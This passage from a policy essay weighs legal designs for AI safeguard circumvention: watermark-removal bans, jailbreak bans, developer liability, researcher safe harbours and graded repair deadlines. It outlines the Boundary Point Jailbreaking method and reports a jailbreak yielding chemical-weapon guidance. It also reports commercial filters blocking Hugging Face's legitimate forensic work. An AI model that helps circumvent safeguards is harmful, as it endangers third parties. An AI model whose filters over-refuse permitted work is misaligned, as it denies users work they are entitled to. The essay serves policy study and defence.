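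A similar effect is possible under the European code. Developers choose which attacks to test against, and are supposed to choose "plausible real-world threats". If a ban drove removal tools off the open market, a developer could argue that attacks with those tools had become less plausible and stop testing for them, even though skilled attackers might still use the tools privately.

### Whom can a removal ban reach?

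A ban will rarely catch someone who removes a watermark at home and posts the result under a false name. It is more likely to work against a company that advertises a removal service, or an app store that distributes one. China's ban on supplying removal tools covers such services, and its Measures require app stores to check how AI apps label their content before accepting the apps.

A ban on removal is easiest to enforce against large platforms, which are known companies and have been stripping provenance data from huge numbers of files without meaning to deceive anyone. California will forbid them to do so knowingly from January 2027. TechNet (2025), which led an industry coalition against the bill that added this rule, called the extra requirements premature and objected to the cost of complying.

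Stopping platforms from stripping labels could save far more of them than a better watermark would. Suppose people make 1,000 labelled AI images and post 950 innocently and 50 to deceive. If the platform stops stripping labels, viewers may see 950 of them instead of none. But the deceivers can remove the labels from their 50 images before posting, and those images cause most of the harm. That harm could even increase, because viewers used to seeing labels might trust a picture without one. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

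California's rule also protects some marks better than others. Under a revision enacted in September 2026, platforms can ignore provenance data that doesn't comply with widely adopted specifications, according to CalMatters (2026). Signed metadata is the only type of marking with established standards for working across different systems, according to the European code. A developer that wants platforms to preserve and display its marks therefore has a reason to prefer metadata, even though a watermark is harder to remove. This could weaken protection against people who want to deceive, even if no developer spends less.

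A removal ban and a robust watermark can also complement each other. Most bans cover only deliberate or malicious removal. If a label vanishes whenever someone takes a screenshot, a person accused of removing it can plausibly blame a screenshot. That excuse is much weaker if the mark normally survives screenshots, cropping and compression. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the file once carried a mark, and may need the developer's records of its output to do so. The European code makes keeping such records optional because of the cost and the risk to privacy.

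Bans could also discourage researchers who find weaknesses in watermarks, as the threats over music watermarks did in 2001. China's ban covers only malicious removal, but a researcher who publishes working code might worry about its rule against supplying tools. The European code lets developers include exceptions for security audits and research in the terms of use it asks them to write. The COPIED Act would exempt platforms researching their own security but not independent researchers, who probably wouldn't need an exemption unless their work furthered a deceptive business practice.

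### Is "technically feasible" a real duty?

Some limit of this kind is necessary, since no developer can build a watermark that survives every attack. The limit still leaves developers with a real duty if regulators compare them. If one company's watermark survives cropping, a competitor can't easily claim that this is infeasible. The competitor could still object to the expense, however, because Article 50(2) also allows for "the costs of implementation".

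The California Act's wording is stricter. Its hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible", and the clause doesn't mention cost. That wording may not last, because California enacted another amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters. The amendment covers more developers and changes their obligations, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). A version of the bill from that spring required the disclosure to fit widely accepted industry standards.

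The European code is more specific about ordinary edits than about attacks. Developers must make their marks robust to a long list of everyday changes, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing and filming a screen. For deliberate attacks, the code sets a general aim to maintain performance as far as feasible, but its detailed instructions only require developers to assess how well their marks survive. That makes some sense given the theoretical limits, but it means a developer could test its watermark against attacks, record a poor result and still argue that it had complied.

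For now, developers test their own marking systems. No recognised benchmarks exist yet, so the code lets developers use their own, and hiring outside experts is optional. National authorities can ask for the documents and for access to the marking system. A regulator with skilled staff could learn a lot from that access, but one that only reads the documents will mostly learn what the developer chose to measure.

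California has no equivalent process, but its Act requires covered developers to give the public a free tool that detects their marks. A journalist could edit a few hundred AI images in ordinary ways, upload them and count how many marks survive. Attackers could use the same tool to check whether they had removed a mark, so the Act lets developers limit access when they can show a security risk. The European code allows similar precautions, and lets developers limit text watermark detection to verified experts while the results remain unreliable.

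Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the California Act, so a journalist who found that the marks were weak couldn't sue. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of breaking the law would cost about $1.8 million, which the largest developers could easily afford. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which would justify spending much more on watermarks if the company expected anyone to test them.

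## Can the law punish circumvention and still reward robustness?

European law requires developers to build watermarks that resist removal but doesn't penalize the people who remove them. China bans removal and sets only minimal requirements for the watermark. A legislature could instead ban circumvention and attach conditions that keep developers from relying on the ban. The five designs worth considering differ a lot in who bears the consequences of a weak safeguard.

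### Protect only safeguards that pass a test

A ban on circumvention could cover only safeguards that have passed a robustness test. A developer with a weak filter would then have no legal protection against circumvention until it built one that passed, much as a company loses trade secret protection if it fails to guard its secrets.

Someone has to write the test for robustness, and attacks change quickly. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak in its new filters, AISI published a stronger method of attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. A flat refusal normally doesn't show attackers how close they came. According to CNAS, the new method gets around this by adding random noise to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and using the proportion that get through as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the noise,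 adjusting the attack text to keep the score up, until the prompts read normally and still work. CNAS says the method makes jailbreaks easier to find, so a standard written in January might have been out of date within months.

Legislatures are too slow to write such a standard. Developers could write their own, but their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An industry body could also write one. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has published an early version of a jailbreak benchmark. Its contributors include people from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as universities, NASA and the research organisation RAND. They probably know as much about attacks as anyone, but some of them would be setting the standard for their own employers.

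A legislature could avoid part of this problem by specifying who does the testing and how often, and letting the testers choose the attacks. A Massachusetts Senate bill would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a survey by disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws. Even that might be too slow, because a filter that passed in mid-January could go untested until mid-May, about three months after AISI published its method.

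The bigger weakness is that the incentive works only if the developer wants the law's protection. A film studio would want to keep its protection under Section 1201. But an AI developer loses little when a jailbreak hurts strangers, so it might not spend much to stay protected by a law that punishes the jailbreaker.

### Lighter sentences for robbing the careless

A milder version of this design would reduce but not remove the attacker's punishment when the safeguard was poor. Harel (1994) argued in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law* for a principle of comparative fault, under which offenders who pick careless victims would get a lighter sentence or none. Civil courts already do something similar when they reduce the damages of a claimant who was partly to blame.

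Harel argued that the discount would encourage precautions, because careless people would get less legal protection, and that it would be fairer, because careless people are more likely to become victims and therefore cost more to protect. In an earlier version, Harel (1993) wrote that the present system exploits cautious people for the sake of careless ones. Ben-Shahar and Harel later claimed that the discount needn't sacrifice deterrence. Presumably they meant that if the threat of reduced protection works, most potential victims will take proper care and few offenders will qualify for the lighter sentence.

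One objection to a lighter sentence for breaking a weak safeguard is that it excuses the offender. A burglar who walks through an unlocked door has done the same wrong as one who picks the lock, and the owner may have left it unlocked because they were old, poor or forgetful. The discount could also shift crime toward less guarded people, because offenders who chose them would face a lighter sentence as well as an easier target.

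The problem is worse for AI safeguards because the careless party and the victim are different. If a developer builds a poor filter and a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, giving the criminal a lighter sentence because the filter was poor weakens the deterrent that protects the hospital, which did nothing wrong.

Harel called for only a "selective introduction" of the principle, which suggests that a court could reduce the penalty for getting past the filter and keep the full penalty for attacking the hospital. That protects the hospital, but it removes most of the developer's incentive to strengthen the filter, since the developer has little reason to care how long someone goes to prison for a jailbreak. Comparative fault makes more sense for copy protection, where the studio that chose the weak lock also loses the sales.

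### Make the developer liable as well

A law could ban circumvention and also make the developer pay for the harm that an inadequate safeguard lets through. In the earlier example with q = e^(−r), raising the developer's share of the harm from a tenth to the whole cuts successful attacks from 100 to 10, even with a ban in place. The developer would still spend less on robustness than it would without the ban, but it would bear all of the resulting harm instead of leaving most of it to other people.

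Europe's product liability directive takes roughly this approach to software, and the FTC's security cases are a weaker American version. American duties specific to AI are newer and narrower. The disclose.io survey counted ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The four laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. But they define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a jailbreak that helps someone rob a small business falls far below that threshold. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers.

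Liability could backfire by making developers reluctant to learn about flaws in their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have feared lawsuits, or nobody may have read the email.

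Courts could remove the advantage of not knowing about a flaw by treating an ignored report as evidence of carelessness. A developer would then face more legal risk from leaving the report unread than from reading it and fixing the flaw.

A duty can also make developers block too much. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July, the filters on leading commercial models blocked its staff's forensic work, so they used an open-weight model instead. Those filters existed before most of the state bills did, but disclose.io worries that a legal duty gives developers a reason never to loosen them. It proposes adding a sentence to each bill to clarify that nothing in the bill requires a developer to restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test.

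### Protect the people who test models

If a ban on jailbreaking exempted good-faith research, it could deter criminals without reducing the testing that pushes developers to fix their filters.

The most detailed proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make a legal promise and a technical one. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA. Under the technical promise, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least offer an open appeal and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid harming users, and stop testing if they came across other people's private data.

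Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves. The proposal would also let universities and nonprofits approve researchers, so that a company couldn't simply turn away its critics. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse through its own access keys.

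The protection depends on what people do, which a court can check afterwards, so criminals can't qualify just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who found a jailbreak, told nobody and used it to write ransomware has broken nearly every condition. A person who reports a flaw but also secretly sells it is a harder case, and an exemption probably does make that person a little safer until somebody finds out about the sale.

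Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a standard set of promises for its customers. Customers that adopt them agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties sue. The promises cover only the adopting company's own systems.

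In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings without consent, even after a fix. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI either had no flaw-reporting programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. Under Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, and can publish after agreeing the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the government forced the model offline. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a stake in how they treat testers, but also first-hand experience of the process.

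The law has changed less than company practice has. None of the ten state bills protects outside researchers. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists published a version of the safe harbour proposal addressed to Congress, but Congress hasn't passed a safe harbour. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers expressly creates no right a defendant could enforce in court. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, may not be looking for a security flaw.

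The Section 1201 exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption until October 2030, except one for repairing medical devices. But the security research exemption gives no defence under the CFAA or the fraud laws that worried Xiao and colleagues. A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors, so a legislature that made jailbreaking a crime would have to write an exemption for security research into the statute.

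### Punish the harm or the sale

A legislature could leave circumvention legal and punish what people do with the result. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025 according to Steptoe (2026), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act applies whether or not the publisher had to get past a filter. Steptoe also reports that a bill in Congress, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would ban using AI or similar technology to impersonate people with intent to defraud.

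These laws apply whether or not there is a safeguard, so a developer can't gain legal protection by adding a token one. They can still reduce spending on safeguards to some extent, because any law that reduces misuse makes a filter slightly less valuable to a developer that loses money from misuse. But they leave researchers and hobbyists free to show the public that a filter is weak.

The law could also punish people who sell jailbreaks or circumvention tools, much as Samuelson and Scotchmer preferred for copy protection. Even a law limited to sales for gain, as Section 1201's criminal penalties are, would reach a business like the one Microsoft sued.

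A ban on sales would miss free tools such as DeCSS, though. Extending the ban to free tools would catch the researchers whom the previous design is meant to protect, unless prosecutors had to prove that the publisher meant to help criminals.

A more serious objection is that punishment for harm may come too late. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. But planning a terrorist attack is already a serious crime almost everywhere, and someone prepared to commit mass murder won't worry about an extra charge for jailbreaking. The model can stop such a person only if it has a filter they can't get around.

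### Grade the flaw and set a deadline

A law could instead require developers to accept reports of jailbreaks and fix them by a deadline. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), the United States had no single federal law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous incidents as of September 2026. In November, Thallam (2026) argued in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could plausibly set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

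In June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published a proposal for handling jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, would run the process with the National Security Agency. They would meet developers monthly to find out whether attackers or defenders were ahead. When someone reported a jailbreak, they would reproduce it, try variants, test it on other companies' models and grade it on four scales.

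| Scale | Least serious | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for a single prompt | Works for many prompts in several subjects |
| Depth | Works for one question and answer | Works while the model carries out a long task |
| Unlocks | Gives minor or already available help | Makes possible severe harm that was otherwise out of reach |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team can do it | Anyone can copy the published prompt |

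Depending on the grade, the response could be a patch, broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, withdrawal of the model from public use.

Anthropic has drafted a similar scale with other companies, for cyber jailbreaks only. It runs from 0 to 4 and has no separate score for depth. It splits diffusion into how easily an attacker can find the technique and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Grading each report when it arrives therefore accounts for such changes better than a fixed test does.

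Neither document sets deadlines in days. CNAS says only that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response. A statute might allow 90 days for a minor flaw and two days for a severe one.

The developer's obligations would depend on the flaws people report, so deterring criminals wouldn't reduce those obligations. The developer could reduce them only by building a filter with fewer flaws or by arguing that the flaws weren't serious.

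For that reason, developers shouldn't do the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers do it now, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in playing down what they find. The pair propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, a group of universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre, but developers can choose whether to respond.

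A deadline is fair only if the developer can meet it, and CNAS itself says that all models are vulnerable in principle. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks much like ordinary security flaws, but it counts something as a security flaw only if it has a specific and feasible fix. A developer rushing to meet a deadline might also block the exact wording in the report without fixing the underlying weakness, or block thousands of harmless requests to be safe.

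The deadline could require the developer to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. The developer could limit the affected abilities to customers it has checked while it works on a repair, and the graders could test the repair with new variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. None of this helps with open-weight models, which the developer can't repair.

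### A filter defeated in an hour

Suppose a developer's cybersecurity filter takes an hour to defeat. A researcher finds a way through it, and a month later a criminal finds the same way, uses the model to write malware, and does $1 million of damage to a chain of dental clinics. The police never catch the criminal. A filter that would have stopped the attack would have cost the developer another $200,000.

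| Law | The researcher | The developer pays | The clinics lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on jailbreaking, with no conditions | Probably keeps quiet | Nothing | $1 million |
| Ban covering only tested safeguards | Can report it, since the filter would fail the test | $200,000, but only if it wants the law's protection | $1 million unless the developer acts |
| Ban plus liability | Probably keeps quiet | $200,000 in advance, or up to $1 million afterwards | Whatever they can't recover |
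| Ban with a research exemption | Can report it | $200,000 if it chooses to act | $1 million unless the developer acts |
| Ban on harmful use and selling tools only | Can report it | $200,000 if it chooses to act | $1 million unless the developer acts |
| Ban plus a deadline for repairs | Can report it safely only if there is also an exemption | $200,000 once it gets the report | Nothing, if the deadline is under a month |

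The lighter sentence Harel proposes would change nothing here, because there is no defendant to sentence. Some of these designs would also require taxpayers to fund the testers or graders.

Liability is the only design that gets the clinics any money after the attack. Whether it also prevents the attack depends on how likely the developer is to have to pay. A better filter is worth $200,000 to the developer only if the developer would otherwise expect a more than one-in-five chance of losing the clinics' lawsuit. The actual chance may be lower, because the clinics would first have to find out which model wrote the malware and then prove that the developer had been careless.

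With an exemption in place, a researcher could report the flaw without fear of punishment, and the report would start the developer's deadline for fixing it. If the developer missed the deadline, the clinics could use the dated report to show that it had known about the flaw and left it open. The three rules therefore work better together than separately, but they all depend on the researcher coming forward. A legislature that passed the ban first and left the exemption for later would lose those reports in the meantime.
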